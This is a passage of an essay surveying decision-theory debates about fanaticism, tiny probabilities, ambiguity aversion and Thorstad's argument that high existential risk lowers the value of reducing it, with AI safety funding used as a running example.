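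If two such games use separate coins and the second pays slightly more than the first at every stage, the second is better by Stochastic Dominance. But once the second game is played, it gives some finite number of lives, and the unplayed first game is better than that number. This is true whatever the result, so by Negative Reflection the second game was not better to begin with, which contradicts Stochastic Dominance. The two principles therefore rule fanaticism out, although the Indus Valley argument relies on both to support it.

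The distant-galaxy argument faces a similar problem if it relies on Separability, Russell's name for the principle that an unaffected part of the world never changes which option is better. Let *W* be a St. Petersburg game in which the coin flips determine the number of lives it yields. Games *X* and *Y* have the same probabilities but yield one life fewer in every outcome. *W* is better than either, so by Separability two copies of *W*, one here and one in the distant galaxy, are better than *X* here and *Y* there.

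Russell then adds one extra coin. On heads, *X* pays one life and *Y* pays 2*W* − 1. On tails they change places. Each game still has the right probabilities, a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three and so on, but together they always pay

1 + (2*W* − 1) = 2*W*

This is exactly what two copies of *W* pay, so the pair would have to be better than itself.

A defender of fanaticism can avoid the contradictions by restricting these principles to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and versions of both arguments then work again. But the restriction has no obvious rationale. The reason for ignoring distant galaxies was that we can't affect them, which is true however many outcomes a gamble has. Wilkinson's strongest argument fails as stated, and its repaired versions are less persuasive because they rely on this restriction. Russell trusts neither side's arguments and doesn't claim to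 know whether fanaticism is true.

### What fanatics have to accept

The St. Petersburg game also causes problems for fanatics in practice. A fanatic who has just won a million lives in the game would give up some of them to swap the rest for a new game. They would do the same after any other result, so they can foresee regretting every possible win.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) assigns a St. Petersburg game a specific infinite value, roughly the base-2 logarithm of an infinite number ω, so a 50% chance of playing is worth half as much as the game itself. In ordinary mathematics, both have the same value, plus infinity. The method requires giving up or restating continuity, a standard axiom about how mixtures of good and bad options compare with options in between. It doesn't solve the problem of fanaticism, because the game is still worth more than any prize it can pay.

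Infinite payoffs pose a worse problem for fanaticism than finite ones. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite good beats any sure good, the same chance of an infinite good must too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. Fanatics in that position would probably still devote nearly all their resources to looking for it, and give up a utopia they could have built. Pursuing infinite value may change less about what people do today, since helping civilisation survive and flourish is plausibly the best way to pursue both finite and infinite goods. But a fanatic's main reason for preventing climate change would still be the remote chance that someone later finds a way to create infinite value.

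### Putting a ceiling on value

You can refuse the devil's later swaps if the value of what he offers levels off. Ordinary caution isn't enough. Someone who maximises the expected square root of the number of lives saved dislikes risk, but still prefers a one-in-a-million chance to a sure thing if its payoff is more than 10<sup>12</sup> times as large. To avoid recklessness, utility (the number that an expected-utility maximiser assigns to each outcome) needs an upper limit. For example, it could be

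*u*(*n*) = *n* / (*n* + 10<sup>10</sup>)

where *n* is the number of good lives. This rises towards 1 but never gets there. If we count only the lives at stake in the decision, saving 1,000 of them for certain scores about 10<sup>−7</sup>. A long shot can never score more than its own probability, so someone with this utility function rejects every chance below about one in ten million, however many lives it offers.

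A bounded utility function has the theoretical advantage of satisfying both Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection, which fanatics can't do. But if *n* counts every good life there has ever been, a donor's decision depends on ancient history, including how happy the ancient Egyptians were, as Wilkinson's arguments imply. Suppose the donor can either save 1,000 lives or take a one-in-100-million chance of 10<sup>16</sup> lives. With no earlier good lives, the formula favours saving the 1,000. If 100 billion good lives have already happened, it favours the long shot, because 1,000 more lives now add so little.

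The ceiling also matters at ordinary probabilities. Suppose 10<sup>10</sup> extra years of happy life would bring you very close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives you 10<sup>10</sup> happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails, and the second 10<sup>80</sup> happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra second counts for more than all the extra years, so you should take the first bet.

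Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, adds that if the value of a population is the sum of the value of its members' lives, bounded theories sometimes favour options that are better for no one and worse for some. Utility also needs a lower bound to avoid recklessness about harms, so at some point more suffering hardly makes things worse. Beckstead and Thomas find that even less plausible than an upper bound on good, and their judgment seems right.

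Someone who finds a ceiling plausible may not be certain of it. Many philosophers think people should handle uncertainty between moral theories as they handle other uncertainty, by maximising expected utility. If every theory that a person takes seriously has a utility function, and the person never goes against a comparison on which all those theories agree, the person's own utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

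*u* = α<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + …

where each weight is positive. If one of the functions has no ceiling, neither does the sum, so a 1% credence in an unbounded theory is enough to make someone reckless. They can avoid this by acting only on the theory they find most likely, but then they ignore every other theory, even one they find almost as likely.

### Ignoring small probabilities

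Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a 1714 letter that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith revived the idea in 2014, as did Bradley Monton in 2019.

Smith argues that decision-making is a practical activity, and no rule for it can demand infinite precision. The rule that we may ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero must therefore allow some margin of error, so we may also ignore outcomes whose probability is close enough to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule then needs a margin of error too. If we may ignore everything below some small probability, we may also ignore everything below twice that probability, then three times, and eventually everything. He adds that Smith seems to prefer a margin that varies from one gamble to another, which would not prevent fanaticism in gambles with only a few outcomes.

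Monton argues that because we only live once, we can't count on long shots to work out on average. Nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-trillion bet often enough for that. Wilkinson thinks this argument has some force when people decide on their own behalf, but that moral decisions are about how the whole world goes. That depends on the choices of countless people, whose long shots would eventually work out.

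That reply works only if there are enough people and chances. In one of Kosonen's stories, Satan offers humanity a toss of a heavily biased coin every fifty years, with bliss on distant planets if it lands heads and fifty years of agony for everyone if it lands tails. Even if people accept all 20 million offers, the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex. The prize is so large that expected-value maximisers accept every time, so they almost certainly suffer for a billion years.

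Our intuitions about small probabilities are also poor evidence for a threshold. Wilkinson cites studies in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than a risk-free one, and in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Few people would defend those judgments on reflection.

Anyone who does set a threshold has to decide how finely to divide outcomes, because the same offer can pass or fail depending on how it is described. Suppose the threshold is one in 100,000 and the devil offers ten happy years with a probability of one half. As a single outcome, this easily passes. But those years might go in a million slightly different ways, each with a probability of one in two million. If we list these separately, every one falls below the threshold and the offer counts as worthless.

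Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, which they call tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the two ends except to break ties. An outcome falls in one of the ends if the probability of doing that badly or worse, or that well or better, is below the threshold. Splitting the ten happy years into a million variants no longer matters, because together the variants still have a probability of one half.

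The threshold still creates two problems. A chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives is no better than a chance of creating one life if the first probability is just below the threshold and the second is just above it. And with a threshold of 0.00001, a large enough payoff at a probability of 0.000011 still beats any sure good, though taking that chance is hardly less of a gamble than taking one at 0.00001.

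Kosonen's main objection is that people who ignore small probabilities are open to money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades that each look good to the person making them but together leave that person worse off for certain. Suppose Anna ignores probabilities below one in 100,000. Bet A gives her a 1.5-in-100,000 chance of saving 10<sup>16</sup> lives and bet B saves one life for certain, so she prefers A. She holds a contract that gives her A if a coin lands heads and nothing if tails.

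1. Before the toss, her chance of saving the 10<sup>16</sup> lives is only 0.75 in 100,000. She ignores it and pays a dollar to replace A with B in the contract.
2. If the coin lands heads, her chance with A would again be 1.5 in 100,000. She pays another dollar to change B back to A.

Anna now has what she started with, minus two dollars. If the coin lands tails, she has nothing and has lost a dollar. Either way, she would have done better to refuse both trades. She loses because she violates Independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't reverse their order. She might avoid the loss by foreseeing the second trade or by making a plan and sticking to it. Kosonen considers such defences and still regards the Independence money pump as a difficult challenge for the view.

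### Cycles

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) shows that rejecting fanaticism across the board requires giving up something very plausible. An EA Forum *Summary* of the paper defines anti-fanaticism, the view he targets, as the claim that some sure improvement is large enough, and some probability small enough, that the improvement outweighs moving that much probability between any two outcomes, however good or bad.

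Suppose the probability is one in a million, and the starting option is a splendid future for certain. An anti-fanatic of this kind welcomes a change that moves one millionth of the probability to a horrible future and adds the improvement to every outcome. After a million such changes, the horrible future is certain, with a million improvements added to it. If it was horrible enough to begin with, it is still much worse than the splendid future. The anti-fanatic prefers each option to the one before it, yet the last option is worse than the first, so the preferences form a cycle.

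Bounded utility avoids the circle because a fixed improvement adds almost no utility when the total is already near its upper or lower bound. But it also makes small probabilities matter a lot in some cases. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was secretly terrible. If the past was as good as everyone thinks, utility is already near the upper bound, and a modest benefit for everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may therefore be better to choose a policy that benefits a few people if the conspiracy theory is true and no one otherwise, even though the theory is almost certainly false.

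You could instead accept that "better than" is not transitive. Each of the devil's swaps is then an improvement, but the final ticket is no better than the first, which exactly matches most people's reactions to the story. Francis finds the view unattractive, at least on its face, because it is hard to see how a series of ever better deals could end with one no better than the first. The view also invites a simple money pump. If you think each swap is an improvement but the last ticket is worse than the first, the devil can charge you a penny per swap and another penny to return your original ticket, leaving you $500.01 poorer with the ticket you started with. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this option, but they say their results are a fair reason to take it more seriously, because they found new problems for the other options and none for this one.

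### Setting the theory aside

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, rejects the choice between the three. He regards formal decision theory as a model useful for certain kinds of decision. Physicists use quantum mechanics and general relativity where each works, although nobody has reconciled them, and people made rational choices long before decision theory had axioms. He thinks we can reasonably disregard the theory's recommendations below some very low probability, though he declines to say exactly what it is.

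In the comments on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that any settled pattern of choices for all of the devil's offers is reckless, timid or nontransitive, whether or not you ever formalize it. Schwitzgebel answered that it is reasonable not to commit in advance to what you would do in such a bizarre situation.

His answer is a good one for hypothetical deathbed bargains. It is less helpful to a donor who must decide this year whether to support AI safety or malaria prevention, because the donor still has to choose where to give the money even if they stop calculating.

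### Three probabilities

The table covers a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a tiny chance of securing 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, Bostrom's estimate for an Earth that stays habitable. It uses the ceiling formula above, counting only the lives at stake, and two thresholds used as examples in the literature.

| Position | 10<sup>−2</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>−20</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
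| Expected value, no ceiling | Long shot | Long shot | 1,000 lives, unless the long shot offers more than 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Bounded utility | Long shot | Long shot | 1,000 lives, whatever the long shot offers |
| Threshold of 10<sup>−5</sup> | Long shot | 1,000 lives, whatever the long shot offers | 1,000 lives, whatever the long shot offers |
| Threshold of 10<sup>−30</sup> | Long shot | Long shot | Same as expected value |
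| Nontransitivity | No verdict without further principles | No verdict without further principles | No verdict without further principles |
| Schwitzgebel | Probability alone is no reason to stop calculating | Probably the same | May stop calculating, with no exact boundary |

At a probability of one in 100, none of these positions gives a reason to dismiss the long shot for being improbable, though some might give other reasons to reject it. Schwitzgebel would also discount the extreme long-term future, where most of the 10<sup>16</sup> lives would be.

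At one in a million, the result depends on numbers that nobody knows how to choose. The threshold of 10<sup>−5</sup> excludes the long shot, but a threshold of 10<sup>−7</sup> would include it. Replacing 10<sup>10</sup> with 10<sup>8</sup> in the ceiling formula also reverses the result. A critic therefore can't settle a dispute about AI safety by citing a threshold without an independent reason for choosing it.

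At a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup>, even an expected-value maximiser saves the 1,000 lives. The critic needs a ceiling or a threshold only against much larger payoffs, such as Bostrom's 10<sup>52</sup> lives in computers. Russell also describes a view, which Tarsney defended in 2020, that Stochastic Dominance is the only rule for ranking risky options. On that view, a wild gamble is often neither better nor worse than the safe choice, so both are permissible. Uncertainty about the rest of the universe, as in the Indus Valley argument, brings this view closer to expected value theory, but how small the probabilities can be for this to hold depends on how wide the uncertainty is.

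All these verdicts assume that we know whose probability to use. Suppose 1,000 people contribute equally to a project that has a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If we may ignore probabilities below 10<sup>−5</sup>, the project's chance is large enough to count. But each contributor's share of that chance is one in a million, so each of them may ignore it, and if they all do, the project never happens.

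## Uncertain probabilities and ambiguity aversion, 2021 to 2026

A threshold for ignoring small probabilities doesn't help donors who can't tell whether their project's probability of success is above or below it. An expected-value maximiser would still choose a single probability, perhaps by averaging the available guesses. Many people don't decide this way even in very simple cases, and some philosophers think they are right not to.

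### Two urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. You pick an urn, draw a ball and win $100 if it has the winning colour. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) note in *The case for strong longtermism* that many people prefer the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this preference. If you avoid that urn when red wins because you think it holds fewer than 50 red balls, you must think it holds more than 50 black ones, so you should choose it when black wins.

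A rule called maxmin expected utility does fit the preference. It starts with a set *P* of admissible probabilities, meaning those that the evidence doesn't rule out, and values each act *a* at its lowest expected value over the set:

*V*(*a*) = min<sub>*p* in *P*</sub> EU<sub>*p*</sub>(*a*)

You then choose the act with the highest *V*. If the second urn could hold anything from 40 to 60 red balls, a bet on it has an expected value between $40 and $60, so it counts as $40 whichever colour you bet on. A bet on the first urn counts as $50. A milder version of the rule takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values. With three quarters of the weight on the lowest, a bet on the second urn counts as $45.

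Risk aversion differs from ambiguity aversion because it applies even when the probabilities are known. Someone who would rather have $45 for sure than bet on the first urn is risk averse, since they know the odds are even.

### The difference made and the total

The choice maxmin recommends depends on what the rule is applied to. Suppose a government can fund either an AI safety project or a health programme that is certain to save 1,000 lives, and two views of AI risk are admissible. On the calm view, catastrophe has a 1% chance and the project changes nothing. On the alarmed view, catastrophe has a 50% chance and the project cuts it to 49%. Eight billion lives are at stake, and for simplicity the 1,000 lives count in full on both views.

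| | Calm view | Alarmed view | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved by the project | 0 | 80 million | 0 |
| Expected lives saved by the health programme | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected survivors with the project | 7.92 billion | 4.08 billion | 4.08 billion |
| Expected survivors with the health programme | 7.92 billion + 1,000 | 4 billion + 1,000 | 4 billion + 1,000 |

If the government applies maxmin to the difference it makes, it funds the health programme, because the project might save nobody. If it applies maxmin to the total outcome, it funds the project, because the alarmed view is the worst case for both options, and on that view the project saves 80 million lives.

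Larger stakes don't change the first result. With 10<sup>16</sup> future lives instead of 8 billion, the project's lowest value is still zero, so using maxmin in this way avoids fanaticism here. But the result depends on extreme pessimism. Under the milder rule, the project ranks higher even when judged by the difference it makes, unless the lowest value gets more than 99.998% of the weight. The project would also match the health programme if, on the calm view, it cut the risk by just one in eight million.

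The second result is fragile too. Suppose a third view is admissible, on which catastrophe has a 50% chance and the project changes nothing. The project's lowest total is then 4 billion survivors and the health programme's is 4 billion plus 1,000, so the health programme does better on both ways of judging. To rely on the total, defenders of a safety project have to argue that it would help even if the danger is severe. Someone who puts the risk at 50% because nobody knows how to control advanced AI may well doubt that it would help.

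### Greaves and MacAskill's two replies

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, then both philosophers at Oxford, defended the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They considered whether ambiguity aversion undermines that view and gave two reasons for thinking it doesn't.

One reason is that altruists should care about ambiguity in the state of the world, if they care about ambiguity at all. Suppose you will already receive $100 if a red ball comes out of the unknown urn, and someone offers you a free $100 bet on black from either urn. The bet on the unknown urn is more ambiguous taken alone, but together with what you already have, it guarantees you $100. Greaves and MacAskill point out that published estimates of extinction risk already range from around 1% to 50%, and they see no reason why funding, say, pandemic preparedness would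 make that ambiguity worse. This argument works well for a project that helps most when the risk is high, but it doesn't answer the third view above.

They also say that ambiguity aversion is irrational, but they cite a fairly wide consensus and give no argument. They cite two papers that defend ambiguity aversion, so the appeal to consensus won't persuade readers who don't already agree.

In *On the desire to make a difference* (2022), Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues gave a fuller argument for judging the total. In their example, Bussaba and Rochana each bet on one of two urns, and one ball is drawn from each urn. Bussaba wins on black and Rochana on red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn saves slightly more, say 10.5. If the chance of black in the unknown urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, maxmin values a bet on that urn at 0.4 × 10.5 = 4.2 lives,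 compared with 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the known urn. Both women therefore choose the known urn. Exactly one of them wins, which saves 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, they would have saved 10.5 for certain.

Their objection to risk aversion about one's own difference is stronger, because it needs only one person. Suppose the world will have a value of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. One act adds 10 either way, while another adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails. People who dislike risk in their own contribution choose the first if the extra amount is small enough. But the first act gives the world an equal chance of ending at 10 or 20, and the second gives it an equal chance of ending at 10 or slightly more than 20. The second is therefore better for the world by Stochastic Dominance. The same paper concedes that ambiguity aversion need not violate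 this principle, and that people may have other reasons for wanting to make a difference, such as a more meaningful life. A donor with such a reason can keep the preference, but can't defend it as pure concern for others.

If someone applies maxmin to the difference a donation makes, their choice depends on the lowest admissible estimates of that difference. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives. Their pessimistic case for AI safety assumes only 10<sup>14</sup> expected future people, a 0.001% risk of AI catastrophe, and $1 billion of spending that removes 0.001% of that risk. On those figures, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.001 lives. They consider this combination of figures unreasonable, and they don't think a reasonable set of probabilities would include it either, though they are less sure of that. If they are right, even maxmin favors AI safety.

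Greaves and MacAskill's figures leave out the chance that a project backfires. They think it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is as likely to do harm as good. That view is easier to accept for the field as a whole than for a particular project whose value AI safety researchers dispute. In *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, supporters and critics were still debating how far anyone can predict or control the far future.

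### Insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, compared three kinds of programme. She assigned a value of −100 to a disaster such as nuclear war, 0 to an ordinary future and 100 to a wonderful one. A steady programme, such as bednet distribution, adds about 1 to the value of the ordinary future. "Existential insurance" lowers the chance of the disaster by one percentage point, and an "existential lottery" raises the chance of the wonderful future by the same amount. Each programme adds 1 to expected value.

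Risk-averse donors give extra weight to bad outcomes, so they prefer the insurance to the steady programme and the steady programme to the lottery. For people who care about how the world goes, risk aversion is a reason to prefer preventing extinction to bednets, although those who favour bednets often say they are avoiding risk.

Ambiguity aversion has the opposite effect. Suppose the insurance might lower the chance of disaster by zero to two percentage points. Its expected benefit is then between 0 and 2. A donor using maxmin counts it as 0 and chooses the steady programme. For a donor who is averse to both risk and ambiguity, the choice depends on which aversion is stronger.

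Buchak, like Greaves and MacAskill, judges total outcomes, and their apparent disagreement comes from different assumptions about what is uncertain. Buchak holds the chance of disaster fixed and lets only the programme's effect vary, so the insurance can only add ambiguity. In the two-view example, the project removes some ambiguity because it raises the total on the alarmed view and leaves it unchanged on the calm one. Buchak accepts that an ambiguity-averse donor may prefer a charity that offsets ambiguity already present in the world.

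Such a donor may also want to split a gift. Suppose one research project helps only if advanced AI arrives soon and another, equally valuable, helps only if it arrives late. Each project's chance of success could be 25% or 75%, but the two chances add up to 100%. Splitting the money equally between them gives a known expected benefit. A foundation that funds many safety projects may therefore face less ambiguity than a donor who supports one of them. Buchak leaves open whether people should think of giving as an individual or a collective enterprise.

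### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

In Buchak's example, the disaster is the worst possible outcome. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) considers a future worse than extinction, in which billions of people live in misery for a billion years. Preventing extinction slightly raises the chance of that future along with the chance of a happy one.

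Pettigrew uses Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. For three outcomes ranked from worst to best, the value of an option is

*u*<sub>1</sub> + *R*(*p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>3</sub>)(*u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>) + *R*(*p*<sub>3</sub>)(*u*<sub>3</sub> − *u*<sub>2</sub>)

Each increase in value gets weight *R*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of reaching at least that value. With *R*(*p*) = *p* this is ordinary expected utility. With *R*(*p*) = *p*<sup>1.5</sup>, a birdwatcher with an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none values the trip at about 35 species, so she prefers a reserve where she is sure to see 49, which most of us would find reasonable.

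Pettigrew then applies this moderate risk aversion to four futures. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy life.

| Future | Value | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10<sup>11</sup> | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 10 million |

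A donation that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 spreads that probability proportionally over the other three futures. This raises expected value by about a billion happy years. Under the risk-averse rule, the happy future's weight falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the miserable future's weight rises to 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future therefore has almost five times the weight of the happy one, although it is 100 times less likely. Under this rule, preventing extinction is worse than doing nothing, and hastening extinction is better.

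Pettigrew extends the argument to people who don't mind risk themselves. In his example, the leader of a roped group of eight hikers has to decide whether to continue towards a summit, and a fall would injure everyone. Three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. He suggests that since most people are risk averse, anyone who chooses for future generations should be too. He doesn't claim that we should hasten extinction, and expects many readers to reject the longtermist's theory of value or consequentialism instead.

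Pettigrew's result is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows. The same formula favours preventing extinction if the miserable future has a chance of one in 100 million instead of one in 10 million, or if art, science and other achievements make the happy future roughly three times as valuable. He also finds that, at this level of risk aversion, the ranking soon changes if both charities spend some of their money on improving whatever future there is.

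Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject the step from the hikers to future generations. They argue that a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent more naturally explains why the leader should turn back. They also show that deferring to future people's attitudes to risk can produce circular advice. Suppose a child born to you now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child, born later, would certainly have a satisfactory life and grow up to love risk. Each child's attitude to risk would favor having had the other. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, goes further and rejects risk aversion in all choices that affect other people's welfare. The issue was still open in July 2026, when Buchak (2026) gave a talk that linked risky choices for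 another person to the problem of distributing benefits and burdens between people.

In their best reply, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept the risk aversion. They argue that someone who fears a long miserable future can work to prevent it directly, for instance by opposing permanent totalitarianism. If two efforts make that future less likely by the same amount, the one that makes a happy or middling future more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, however risk averse you are. They add that people are unlikely to give up having children voluntarily, so an attempt to hasten extinction would probably involve violence and could make the miserable future more likely.

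The direct approach includes some AI safety work. Greaves and MacAskill discuss cases in which a superintelligent system locks in a bad future for a large population that would exist either way. A risk-averse person has an extra reason to prevent such outcomes, so Pettigrew's argument is mainly an objection to AI safety work that prevents extinction without improving the future that follows.

### Too unreliable for policy

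In the summer of 2024, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor raised a more practical worry about uncertain probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a forecaster's guess doesn't count as a justification. They don't object to private decision makers using the forecasts, so donors can accept their argument and keep giving.

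An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment. In one elaborate forecasting tournament, the high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the low estimates from skilled forecasters.

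A good track record can't show whose estimates of very unlikely events to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second could put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, 10,000 times too high. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

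An August 2024 episode of the podcast Doom Debates, *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??*, dismissed the essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, the theory that people should hold degrees of belief and update them on evidence. This criticism is partly misplaced, since Narayanan and Kapoor allow that unique events can have probabilities and object that the estimates for AI extinction lack support. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical forecasts because they show who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor already welcome forecasts of AI progress, but they deny that skill at making them carries over to predicting extinction.

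The advice is the weaker part of their essay. They want governments to choose policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader commented that nobody can be confident restrictions would increase a risk that nobody can estimate. The reader added that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.

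Narayanan and Kapoor's test resembles maxmin over the difference made. In the two-view example, the safety project fails the test because it costs money and achieves nothing on the calm view, even though it would save 80 million expected lives on the alarmed view. Fire brigades would also fail if a town had to justify them on the assumption that it will have no fires. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that towns have records of fires, and that banning a technology costs far more than a fire engine. Both points are fair, but they support asking for stronger evidence as a policy becomes more costly, a more moderate rule than requiring every policy to be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible.

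Another reader doubted that anyone can estimate how much a policy would change the risk from AI. One can estimate the danger from asteroids with and without action. But AI poses no danger unless people build it, and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that. It is therefore unclear what "no action" would mean as a baseline for judging a policy.

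## Thorstad's argument that high risk lowers the value of reducing it, 2022 to 2023

David Thorstad, then a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, starts by granting that existential risk this century is very high, a view he calls existential risk pessimism. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, doubt that anyone can put a useful number on extinction by AI. Thorstad sets existential risk at 20% in his calculations, which is close to published estimates. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants in a 2008 Oxford conference gave human extinction by 2100 a median chance of 19%.

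Many pessimists also accept what Thorstad calls the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. Thorstad (2022) argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that the two views conflict, because on most of the assumptions he tried, a higher risk makes reducing it less valuable. The views can seem to support each other, since people usually have more reason to deal with a likely threat than with an unlikely one. *High risk, low reward* is the journal version of the argument.

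Thorstad wants to persuade pessimists using assumptions they accept. He multiplies values by probabilities, as they do, and his argument still works if every happy future life counts in full.

### The Simple Model

Thorstad takes his starting point, the Simple Model, from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It has three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r* of catastrophe, and every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. Humanity gets the value of a century only by surviving it. The chance of surviving *i* centuries in a row is (1 − *r*)<sup>*i*</sup>, so the expected value of the future is

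*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth 4*v*, or four times the value of one century. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*. The risk works like a discount rate. A rate of 20% per century is only about 0.2% a year, far less than the several percent a year that economists commonly use, but it still reduces the weight of a century 2,000 years from now to about 1%.

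Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and has no effect on later centuries. If humanity survives this century, it gets *v* and then faces the same prospects as before, so survival is worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*. The project raises the chance of survival by *fr*. Its value is therefore

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

In this model, the level of risk cancels out because a higher risk means more danger to remove but proportionally less future to save. Halving a risk of 20% raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth 5*v*. Halving a risk of 0.1% raises the chance by only 0.05 percentage points, but survival is worth 1,000*v*. Both projects are worth 0.5*v*, half the value of a century. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only as much as one century.

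Comparing cuts of the same number of percentage points makes things worse for the pessimist, who might call that comparison fairer on the grounds that halving a risk of 20% is much harder than halving a risk of 2%. If *f* is now the amount subtracted from the risk, so that *r* becomes *r* − *f*, the project is worth *fv*/*r*, which falls as the risk rises. A cut of 0.01 percentage points is worth 0.0005*v* at a risk of 20% and 0.1*v* at a risk of 0.1%, which is 200 times as much.

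If existential risk stays at 20% per century, the model lowers Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the value of a 10<sup>−8</sup> reduction in risk from 100 million lives to 50. Bostrom assumed a population of a billion, so a century contains about a billion lives. At a constant 20% risk, survival this century is worth five billion lives, and cutting this century's risk by 10<sup>−8</sup> is worth that fraction of the total.

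### Centuries that grow in value

Future centuries may be better than this one because more people may live in them, with longer and happier lives. Thorstad first lets value grow linearly, so the tenth century from now is worth 10*v*. A relative cut of *f* in this century's risk is then worth *fv*/*r*. If value grows quadratically, the tenth century is worth 100*v* and the cut is worth *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*<sup>2</sup>. An appendix covers cubic growth. The table gives the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk, for example from 20% to 18%.

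| Growth in the value of a century | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | about 5 million *v* |
| Cubic | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | about 75 million *v* | about 75 billion *v* |

Growth raises the value of the cut at every level of risk, but much more for optimists. The cut is 100 times as valuable at a risk of 0.2% per century as at 20% under linear growth, and about 11,000 times as valuable under quadratic growth. This is because growth puts most of the value in distant centuries, which humanity will almost certainly never reach if it faces a 20% risk every century. Even under quadratic growth, a pessimist gets less than five centuries' worth of value from the cut.

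The physical rationale for cubic growth is that if people settled space in every direction at a constant speed, the volume they occupied would grow with the cube of time. Thorstad doubts that a civilisation would keep expanding in every direction for many centuries, and he points out that the expansion would have to begin soon to support the pessimist's argument.

Exponential growth is a bigger problem for his argument. At a risk of 20% per century, the value of the future becomes infinite if each century is at least 25% better than the last, which takes growth of just over 0.2% a year. Thorstad's figures stop at 20% growth per century, where the 10% cut is worth 0.6*v*. He thinks exponential growth in value can't last. Average income per person is now about $12,000 a year, and at 2.1% annual growth it would pass $10<sup>100</sup> within 110 centuries. Wealth also doesn't translate directly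 into wellbeing, since someone a million times richer than another person is presumably not a million times better off.

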